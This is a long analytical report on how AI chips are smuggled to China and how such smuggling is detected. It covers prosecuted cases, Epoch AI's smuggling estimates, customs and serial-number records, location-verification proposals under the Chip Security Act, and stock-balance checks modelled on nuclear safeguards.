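Small parcels sent by courier still have a waybill, but the sender writes the description. American exporters must normally file Electronic Export Information for goods worth at least $2,500, and for goods that need a licence they must file whatever the value. Sending even one restricted chip from the United States to China therefore requires a filing, though a smuggler without a licence is unlikely to file honestly.

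Travellers probably carry only a small share of smuggled chips. At six chips a trip, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 would have required almost 78,000 trips, or more than 100 a day. A suitcase can hold loose cards but not an eight-chip server. Carrying chips by hand makes more sense for a university laboratory or a small company than for a large data centre.

| Disguise | Check that could expose it | What might look wrong |
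|---|---|---|
| An invented brand on an Nvidia board | Photographs of the opened goods | The "adapter" looks like Nvidia's published pictures of the board |
| A false description at the true price | Declared value per kilogram | The price is far too high for adapters or electrical switches |
| A false description at a false price | Payment records | The buyer paid many times the declared value |
| A false product code or blank classification | Weight and number of pieces | Each item is much heavier than the product declared |
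| An end user who knows nothing about the order | A call to the supposed end user | Nobody there ordered the chips |
| An end user who is part of the scheme | Payment records and a visit to the data centre | The money came from someone else, or the building cannot run the servers |
| A shell company as shipper or consignee | A visit to its address and a check of who paid | The company has no staff there and did not pay for the goods |
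| Dummy servers with genuine stickers | Weight, then switching on a random sample | A hollow copy is too light, or the machine does not work |
| Chips in a traveller's luggage | A baggage scan and the original seller's payment records | The bag contains undeclared electronics, or the buyer cannot account for the chips |

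## How were the schemes found, and how much went unseen?

When the source of the first warning is publicly known, it was usually a supplier, an informant or an official who checked on a customer. Shipping records mostly helped later, when investigators needed to know what had moved, when and by which route.

| Case | First publicly known warning | What shipping records added |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia order (US) | A supplier and Nvidia doubted the buyer in early 2024 | Nothing, because no servers left |
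| Super Micro insiders (US) | A BIS notice to Super Micro about its customer | The route, and a surge in deliveries after an earlier halt |
| ALX Solutions (US) | A BIS check could not find the supposed Singaporean end user at its address | At least 21 shipments to forwarders and shipping companies |
| Operation Gatekeeper (US) | Wrong shipping information on a consignment in Atlanta | False destinations and changing consignees |
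| Janford Realtor (US) | Not public | The route through Malaysia and Thailand |
| Earthmade Computer (US) | Not public | The route through Malaysia and Singapore |
| Aperia and others (Singapore) | An anonymous tip | The servers' journey as far as Malaysia |
| B300 servers (Taiwan) | Not public | Probably the breakdown of routes |
| Airport seizures (Malaysia) | Customs inspections; the reason for choosing the cargo is not public | False descriptions, and a link to three other shipments |

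### What first raised suspicion

American charging documents do not have to explain how an investigation began. One Department of Justice affidavit in the Gatekeeper case states that it includes only enough to show probable cause and omits other facts the agent knows. Shipping records may therefore have started more cases than the table shows, especially since BIS can search American export filings that outsiders never see.

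Singapore police acted on an anonymous tip, not a request from another government, according to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025). Singapore then asked Malaysia and the United States to help find out whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. An informant inside a company may know who the real customer is, which even complete customs declarations would not reveal.

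In the ALX case, BIS physically checked the address ALX had given for an end user in Singapore but could not find the company there. Such a visit needs no access to foreign customs records, but it works only if the false customer has no presence at the address. Investigators later traced ALX's shipments, including one from December 2024 that was misleadingly labeled and contained unlicensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced the arrests in August 2025, by which time ALX had allegedly been exporting chips for almost three years.

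A warning does not necessarily stop a scheme. BIS told Super Micro it had concerns about Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer, long before prosecutors charged anyone. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* connects the indictment to OBON, a company in Thailand whose reported dealings closely match those of Company-1. OBON's imports of AI servers fell during a halt in October 2024, then surged in April and May 2025, according to trade data.

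The surge coincides with the few weeks in which at least $510 million of Super Micro's servers allegedly went to China. If OBON was Company-1, the largest documented burst of smuggling began about six months after the first intervention, and the servers went to Thailand, so they cannot explain Taiwan's record exports to Malaysia in April 2025.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds that Super Micro's compliance staff had placed on Company-1's orders, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Blockport reports that OBON paid one auditor's off-site expenses during a visit in August 2025. The indictment came in March 2026, 17 months after the halt.

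### The Georgia order

Suppliers stopped the scheme in the Georgia case before any servers left. In March 2026 prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. The charges remain unproven. The following account comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*.

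The three allegedly began working together in May 2023, planning to buy servers from a Californian hardware company in the names of Thai businesses. In June, in a group chat called "GPU Partnership", Kelly said that the supplier wanted more details of English's company, including its customers and revenue. Kelly pointed out that an established reseller would have a good website and published earnings reports. English replied that he had faked such material weeks earlier. In July, Zheng sent the group a message about what Nvidia's chips were worth in China, which prosecutors cite as evidence that all three knew where the servers would go.

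In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate saying the servers were not bound for China or any other country with heightened export requirements. The price, about $227,000 a server, was unremarkable, but the order was large for a buyer with no known record of running data centres.

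English paid more than $20 million in January 2024, about 12% of the price. That month, while arranging a compliance review, English asked the supplier to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The supplier noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. It also pointed out that American companies could not sell the chips to businesses headquartered in China.

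Nvidia then made its own enquiries, and in early February its staff in Thailand learned that the supposed buyer knew nothing of the order. The sale did not go ahead. *‘Do Not Mention China’* (Lucas, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement.

In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that described customers in China, "a banned country for distribution", and profits of millions of dollars an order. Less than half an hour later, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China because it would attract the American government's attention. Zheng added that things they only talked about could not be used as evidence. In April, English tried to buy another 500 servers from the same supplier in the name of a second Thai company and signed a new end-user certificate, but that sale also failed.

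English signed both certificates without difficulty, so the forms did not stop the scheme. A careless request to add two people to an email helped raise suspicion, and a direct enquiry to the named buyer, a Thai company, then exposed the false order. The enquiry worked because the company was not involved in the scheme.

No shipping record could have revealed the Georgia scheme, because nobody exported anything. If the supplier had filled the order, the first record would have been an American export filing for servers going to a real Thai company. The sale would have looked lawful, since most buyers in Thailand needed no licence at the time.

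More than two years passed between Nvidia's enquiry and Zheng's arrest on 22 March 2026. Investigators might have needed that time to obtain messages and build a case, or they might have decided to wait until they could arrest Zheng in the United States. Kelly and English surrendered three days after Zheng's arrest.

### Do records only help after the event?

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) argue in *5G CATS* that investigators pieced together diversions such as ALX's and Earthmade's from shipping and payment records, months or years later. They are engineers proposing a way to locate chips by radio, so they have a reason to stress what paper records miss. But the dates in several cases support them. Prosecutors indicted Earthmade's owner in late September 2026 over conduct in 2023 and 2024, at least 20 months after the last alleged export.

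Authorities did intercept some consignments. In Operation Gatekeeper, BIS agents stopped the consignment in Atlanta while the scheme was still running. It is unclear whether this started the investigation or agents were already watching Hsu, who the Department of Justice says had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. American investigators also stopped the last two Janford consignments, and Malaysian customs found servers at Kuala Lumpur airport before they left.

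Officers could act in these cases because the goods were still within reach when someone found the problem. Most of the other records concerned goods already in another country, where the officers who could read the export filing had no power to open the boxes.

The rise in OBON's imports might have been useful while the scheme was operating. BIS already suspected Company-1, so it needed only to learn that this one customer had started receiving large deliveries again, not to search world trade for anomalies. Super Micro had this information in its sales records from the start, but two of its senior people allegedly belonged to the conspiracy. Thai import declarations would have been an independent source if BIS had received them promptly.

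Once investigators suspect a company, they may use its records to find earlier shipments that nobody questioned at the time, as happened with ALX. This affects estimates of undetected smuggling, because a scheme can go unnoticed for years and still eventually count as detected.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling in April 2026. It estimated that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, with computing power equal to that of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). Newer chips count as more than one H100 and older chips as less than one, so the 400 A100s in the Janford case count as 126.

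Epoch AI began with a list of alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations. It excluded attempts known to have failed, such as the Georgia order. The list covers about 157,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 282,000 H100s.

Two entries account for 89% of that computing power. The Super Micro case contributes 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips another 111,000. The Megaspeed entry is particularly uncertain, because those chips may never have been diverted. By contrast, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 Hao Global chips that Hsu's plea agreement indicates reached China, although Hsu had agreed to buy about 7,000.

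Epoch AI next allowed for allegations that might be false or exaggerated. It treated the value of the Super Micro servers that reached China as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the number of diverted Megaspeed chips as between zero and 50,000. It also reduced all the alleged amounts by about 20% for inaccurate reporting, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94% for the accurate share.

Then it divided by the share of smuggling that it believes has come to light. The calculation is roughly:

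smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI ran this calculation many times with randomly chosen values for each uncertain number, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The median for this half of the work was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A single calculation with middle values gives a similar answer. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing that by 20% gives 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 612,000.

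If all of Megaspeed's chips turned out to be in warehouses, the estimate from the simple calculation would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000. The calculation divides the number of chips on the list by the detection rate, so each doubtful chip on the list adds four to the total.

The second half of the estimate is based on sellers in China, where selling these chips is not a crime and sellers advertise openly. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times reported nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025) by a range for the number of chips each sold per year (204 to 12,000). For example, 75 sellers with annual sales of 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year.

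Epoch AI allowed for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times had found one, Gate of the Era, that sold nearly $400 million of chips. Epoch AI then raised the total to include chips that bypass resellers, assuming that resellers handle about 82% of chips. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

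The two results describe the same chips at different points on their journey, so Epoch AI averaged them instead of adding them. It gave more weight to the list of diversions because some of those entries rest on indictments with specific quantities. The combined median is above 615,000, the midpoint between the two medians, even though this weighting would tend to pull it below. This is because both distributions have long tails of very large values, so an average of one draw from each is often pulled up by the larger one.

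Averaging also narrows the interval, since an error in one method can offset an error in the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors are largely unrelated. Both methods depend partly on what journalists found, and several brokers appear in Epoch AI's evidence for both diversion and resale, so the interval may be somewhat too narrow.

### The detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of AI chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% draws on research into other offences, including tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI considers chip smuggling easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier sales. But BIS has to investigate companies in Malaysia or Thailand with help from governments that may have no equivalent law, whereas a tax authority can audit any taxpayer in its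 own country.

Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The table applies rates from both ranges to the 153,000 H100-equivalents left after the adjustments above.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low end of both ranges | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | Epoch AI's median | 612,000 |
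| 33% | Corporate fraud | 464,000 |
| 60% | High end in the footnote | 255,000 |
| 80% | High end in the main text | 191,000 |

The total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%. The inconsistency between the text and the footnote matters less, because both ranges have the same low end and nearly the same median. It mainly affects the lowest plausible total, which is about 64,000 higher with the footnote's range.

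The footnote's range is probably the one in the model. It gives the median as 24.5%, which is the geometric mean of 10% and 60% (√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245). A lognormal distribution with that range would have the same median, and Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in the model. With an upper end of 80%, the median would be about 28%.

New cases can change the estimate as much as the choice of detection rate does. Before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case in March 2026, the cases on Epoch AI's list would have added up to half as much computing power. Applying a 25% detection rate in February would have given a much smaller total, with no sign that half the evidence was missing. Because a few very large schemes may account for so much of the trade, the number of known cases is a poor guide to how much remains hidden.

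Earthmade became public five months after Epoch AI published. Its roughly 8,500 chips would add around 5% to the number on the list. The increase in computing power would be smaller, because the servers also contained A100s and gaming cards, and some of the sales took place in 2023.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI compared its results with two earlier estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. The figures below are from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

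| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

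Epoch AI's total for both years is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power, but its number of chips is only 23% higher than the sum of the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, which included more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were Blackwells, based on the Super Micro indictment, Megaspeed's purchases and the Financial Times investigation.

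The three estimates support each other less than they appear to, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method of counting sellers, and some of its numbers, from CNAS. If many of the 70 to 100 reported sellers had no chips, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's list of diversions is the only part of the comparison that does not rest on counting sellers, and it depends on the detection rate.

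### What searches and prosecutions are likely to miss

The 50 shipments that C4ADS found by searching records for chip names were worth $13.4 million. That is 2.6% of the $510 million of servers that one scheme allegedly sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Over about three weeks, the alleged shipments average $24 million a day, more than C4ADS found in three years of records.

At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would be worth roughly $14.6 billion. C4ADS found about 0.09% of that value. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the share would be only about 0.2%.

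Prosecutions reveal far more smuggling by value, but they are also an unrepresentative sample. American prosecutors can charge people anywhere, but they need to arrest them to hold a trial. All their main cases involve a seller or a defendant in the United States. Liaw and Sun were arrested in California, while Chang, who lives in Taiwan, remains at large. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells to a Malaysian company with a Chinese customer, the scheme may break American law just as clearly, but the FBI may have nobody it can arrest and no American export filing to examine.

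Cases outside the United States suggest that such schemes exist. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the charges in Taiwan as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Malaysian customs seized two consignments in 2026, both travelling between other Asian countries. Singapore's prosecutors have to rely on fraud charges, so they might have no case against a buyer whose supplier knew the truth.

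An invented example shows how badly uneven detection could distort the picture of smuggling routes. Suppose that half of all smuggled chips involve someone in the United States, and that investigators eventually find 50% of those but only 5% of the rest. They would find 27.5% of smuggled chips overall, close to Epoch AI's median, but 91% of the chips they found would have an American connection. The estimated total could then be about right even though the known cases gave a very misleading impression of who was smuggling and how.

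Journalists correct part of this bias. American prosecutions account for about half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and Megaspeed, which reporters investigated, accounts for nearly 40%. But reporters are more likely to notice a company that buys billions of dollars of hardware than one that buys eight servers at a time.

Suppliers also check larger orders more closely. A broker calling himself William told reporters that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation of a $120 million order because it was so large. In Taiwan, staff had to visit a client only if it bought more than eight high-end servers. Small schemes are therefore probably more common than the prosecutions suggest, though it would take more than a thousand eight-server orders to match the number of chips in the Super Micro case.

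## Could improved customs records verify where AI chips are held?

Reporters and prosecutors may never notice a broker who ships eight servers at a time. Software that compared customs declarations might still find the pattern, but only if the declarations identified AI chips and covered both ends of the journey, and at present they rarely do either.

### Tariff codes and serial numbers

The tariff lines that U.S. Customs and Border Protection uses to tax the H200 and similar chips apply only to imports. The United States does not seem to have an equivalent for exports, and it is unclear whether Taiwan or Malaysia has one.

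Creating an export code for AI servers would be routine. A U.S. committee splits import and export codes when someone needs more detailed figures. In July 2026, it separated certified organic Brussels sprouts from other kinds, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026). But researchers could compare American and Malaysian figures for AI servers only if both countries defined the category the same way.

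If China and Malaysia used matching codes for AI servers, researchers would know how much of the $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' figures consisted of those servers. If the codes also followed performance limits, researchers could distinguish H100 servers from the legal H20 ones, which they cannot do from prices. The codes would not have exposed the shipments described as "adapters" in Operation Gatekeeper or "components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, because smugglers who invent a description also pick a code to fit it.

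A narrow code can also reveal commercial secrets. If only two companies import AI servers in a given month, each can subtract its own imports from the published total to find its rival's. A statistics office might withhold the figure to prevent this. Customs agencies could still use it, but outside researchers would be no better off.

Listing serial numbers on customs declarations would let analysts compare shipments much more closely. Analysts could not tell whether the A100s that Malaysian companies imported from India were the ones that later left for Chengdu. If both declarations had listed serial numbers, a computer could have checked immediately whether they matched. Manufacturers already keep these numbers electronically, so listing 72 of them for a rack would take little work. Checking them at an airport would be more disruptive, because officers would have to open crates and delay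 urgent cargo. Companies might also object that the lists show how many chips each customer bought and where it put them.

In the Super Micro case, brokers allegedly moved genuine serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, so a serial number on a declaration or a box is weak evidence by itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose a stronger use for serial numbers, in which BIS would keep a central register of chips and their owners. It would select chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner whose chips were secretly in Shanghai would struggle to meet the deadline.

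A few requests could be enough. If Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips had really gone, a request for five of its 136,000 chips would have included at least one missing chip about 90% of the time:

1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The owner would have to remove working chips, but data centres do that anyway. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. BIS could also lend a spare while it examined the original. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The register would miss any re-exports that resellers and foreign governments declined to report.

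### Permits and shared records

Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 created a record of AI chips leaving the country, a stage that American filings don't cover. If the rule had existed in 2023 and 2024, Earthmade's alleged shipments from Malaysia to China would have needed permits, though a smuggler would presumably have lied on the application or not applied. In the two airport seizures, officers found the servers by inspecting cargo, and the rule then gave them grounds to hold the servers.

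The rule burdens honest traders too. It requires thirty days' notice for cargo that normally changes planes within hours, so some forwarders will choose another airport, and smugglers can do the same. Most of the B300 servers that reached China from Taiwan allegedly went through Indonesia, and Company-1 may have been in Thailand.

Governments could cover more of the route by sharing customs data. The United States already uses Canada's import records, but it uses them to replace its own export figures. To catch smugglers, governments would have to keep both sets of records and compare them shipment by shipment.

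Getting customs records quickly matters as much as having access to them. If Thai figures on OBON's spring 2025 imports had arrived a year later, they would have helped only the prosecutors.

The main obstacle is political. Customs agencies promise traders confidentiality, and Malaysia or Singapore would have to share the records of companies that may have broken no local law in order to help enforce an American one. They might more readily accept a narrower exchange. For example, BIS could send the serial numbers of one suspicious consignment, and Malaysian customs could reply only that the goods had left the country or that it had no record of their leaving.

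Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend that states monitor shipments, track chip inventories and report suspicious shipments to allies. The aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which is in rival powers' shared interest. They call this work a "wicked" problem because states must keep adapting as smugglers respond to each fix, but they consider adding a location feature to a chip's firmware a "tame" technical task.

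### Automated screening at BIS

BIS also has trouble using the records it already receives. Avellar and Grunewald blame a small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully solve the problem. They propose an online platform where exporters would upload licences, invoices, waybills and customer checks. Language models would compare the names, quantities and destinations, and officials would review the mismatches.

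Such software might have flagged the "adapters", because their export filings and bill of lading named different destinations. It might also have flagged ALX's repeated shipments to freight forwarders. It would probably have missed the Super Micro shipments, because their papers could have been consistent.

False alarms would limit the value of software that flags suspicious customs filings. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 filings are false, and that the software flags 90% of the false filings and 5% of the honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, would be correct. Officials would also have to investigate the other 495, which would delay honest exporters.

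Screening also requires records of the shipments. BIS received no licence application for most AI chips bound for Malaysia before November 2026, and no export filing for servers that left from Taiwan. In June 2025 researchers recommended requiring exporters to notify BIS of advanced AI chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). If that requirement had covered shipments from Taiwan, BIS would have had its own count of the hardware behind Malaysia's import surge. The November 2026 licence requirement now provides much of this information, except for exempt recipients with an American parent.

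### Following a sample of chips through the papers

An auditor could take a random sample of exported chips, instead of screening every filing, and follow each chip through every document from the manufacturer to the data centre. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities trace goods in a similar way. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the auditor could be BIS, the exporter's own compliance staff or an outside firm accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet.

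The auditor would first check that the export was authorised by comparing the parties, quantities and destination on the purchase order, invoice, end-user statement and export filing with those on the licence or licence exception. The auditor would then check that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the waybill, and the receiving reports and inventory logs at the destination.

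Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, based on their judgement rather than a test. On their scale, "low" means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. One reason is that people can forge the papers or hide a buyer behind layers of companies, and another is that chips are difficult to follow through foreign resellers. They would therefore use the check mainly to confirm that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. That would leave out sales between resellers, such as the 917 servers that Aperia allegedly sold to two other companies in Singapore.

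An invented example shows how much forgery matters. If smugglers have diverted 5% of a company's exported chips, a sample of 100 will almost certainly (99.4%) include at least one of them. But the auditor sees only papers. If forged papers pass inspection nine times out of ten, the chance of finding a diverted chip falls to about 39%:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes each forgery has an independent chance of being caught, when a smuggler whose template gets past the auditor once can probably reuse it successfully every time.

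The check would have worked against ALX if the auditor had required an intake record from a data centre, because the goods went to forwarders and shipping companies. It would have been less effective against Company-1, which did take delivery of Super Micro's servers and could have produced genuine receipts.

To make up for these weaknesses, Avellar and Grunewald would add more thorough checks on high-risk customers before a sale to the document check. The exporter would collect the names of a customer's owners, directors and sites, then search for links to restricted companies with specialised software. They also suggest combining several ways of checking where chips are, so that a cheap method can trigger a more expensive one.

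| Method | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Low | Forged papers and resale |
| Thorough customer checks | Medium | Incomplete ownership data, and no monitoring after the sale |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, and dummy servers |
| Random return requests | High | Replicas, and the need for a register |
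| Location checks by signal delay | High | No view of chips in transit or storage |

### The Chip Security Act and location checks

Congress may soon require exporters to use one or more of these methods under the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In July, supporters moved to add it and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

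Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Scott's was the last approval needed. As of 5 December 2026, the Act was not yet law.

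The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. That could mean inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters because an attestation would be one more document a smuggler could falsify. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. With enough notice, an owner could prepare a warehouse of dummy servers.

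Carrying out the bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The office also expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year. But that figure covers only the requirement that companies that don't need an export licence give BIS information on request. The office does not count the conditions for obtaining a licence as mandates, so its estimate leaves out most of what chipmakers might spend on location checks.

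A location check uses a signal's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot easily impersonate it. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

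A chip secretly moved to Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. Measuring this delay could not reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, but American export controls treat both as China.

Real networks are slower and less regular than a straight fibre, so the verifier has to allow extra time for honest replies. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond lets a smuggler hide a chip about 100 kilometres farther away and relay its answers. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package to reduce the variation. In simulations, their system rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres, but nobody has built it, and it could not help with chips already sold.

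Simpler versions are closer to use. Engineers have demonstrated a basic delay check on H100s, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But Nvidia's existing monitoring software is optional, and an operator who installs it can remove it.

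The chip industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, Newsroom America reported. Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that trade associations are asking for proof that the technology works at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

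The industry also objects that foreign governments may distrust chips that report their location, and so buy from someone else, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If enough of them did, fewer of the world's chips would carry the feature.

Location checks and customs records cover different parts of a chip's life. A chip in a crate cannot respond to a signal, so only paperwork covers the period between factory and data centre, when most of the known diversions took place. Once installed, a chip can respond every day, but it may never cross another border and so may generate no more customs records. A chip that does not respond could be in storage, broken or running in China without an outside connection. Investigators could at least use the export record to identify which chips should be responding.

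### Checking a limit on chip stocks

Suppose that several countries agreed to limit how many AI chips each could hold. Inspectors would then need a total for each country, and they could calculate it from a simple balance:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Production means chips finished in the country during the year, and retirements are chips that the country destroys or that fail permanently. Customs records cover only imports and exports. In the invented example below, a country misstates every entry by 3%, always in the direction that makes its stock look smaller. Quantities are in H100-equivalents.

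| Entry | True quantity | Declared quantity | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | 1,940,000 | 60,000 |
| Production | 300,000 | 291,000 | 9,000 |
| Imports | 1,000,000 | 970,000 | 30,000 |
| Exports | 200,000 | 206,000 | 6,000 |
| Retirements | 100,000 | 103,000 | 3,000 |
| Closing stock | 3,000,000 | 2,892,000 | 108,000 |

The country has hidden 108,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If the annual flows and their 3% errors stay the same, the country hides another 48,000 each year, and the hidden stock reaches 204,000 after three years.

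Honest mistakes would usually cancel out in part. If each entry had an independent error of typically 3%, the error in the closing stock would typically be about 68,000:

√(60² + 9² + 30² + 6² + 3²) ≈ 68 thousand

If inspectors followed the common statistical rule of raising an alarm only at twice the typical error, they would ignore any discrepancy below 136,000. They would therefore miss the hidden cluster, which is well below that threshold.

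Current customs data would not come close to 3%, because they record value more reliably than the number of chips. Malaysian customs valued one batch of seized servers at about $180,000 each and another at about $400,000 each. At those prices, $3 billion of imports could mean nearly 17,000 servers or 7,500. Separate codes and serial numbers would therefore matter more for verifying a limit on stocks than they do for catching smugglers.

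The case for using customs records is that a country can falsify its own records but not its partners'. If it declares 970,000 imported chips and its suppliers report sending it a million, there is a mirror gap of 30,000. A country that makes no AI chips has imported almost all of its stock, so verifiers could also check its opening stock against its suppliers' past records.

Partners' records are less useful against a country that makes its own chips. In the example, they could expose at most the 36,000 hidden in imports and exports. The other 72,000, two-thirds of the total, are hidden in the opening stock, production and retirements. Chips made in China can go to a Chinese data centre without a customs declaration. Border records also don't show whether a country scrapped its old chips or only listed them as scrapped, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to verify that obsolete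 chips are decommissioned.

Trading partners may also be wrong or dishonest. If a front company in Malaysia buys servers for a Chinese state laboratory, Taiwan truthfully reports an export to Malaysia. The deception succeeds if the servers then leave Malaysia declared as "components". Today a Chinese importer often has little reason to lie to Chinese customs, but a limit on China's stock of AI chips would give both the importer and the government a reason to hide servers. Two governments could agree to omit a shipment from both sets of records. Beijing would be unlikely to accept Taiwanese export figures as an independent check on American imports.

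Inspectors would need evidence from outside the trade system. In eight-chip servers drawing 10 kilowatts each, 108,000 H100s would use about 135 megawatts before cooling. Infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But the imaging could not distinguish AI work from other heavy computing, and a country could spread the hidden chips among data centres already declared.

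Meters built into AI chips could one day record how much computing the chips do. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on the same kind of balance. Its inspectors start with a plant's opening stock, add what came in and subtract what left. They compare the result with a physical count and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

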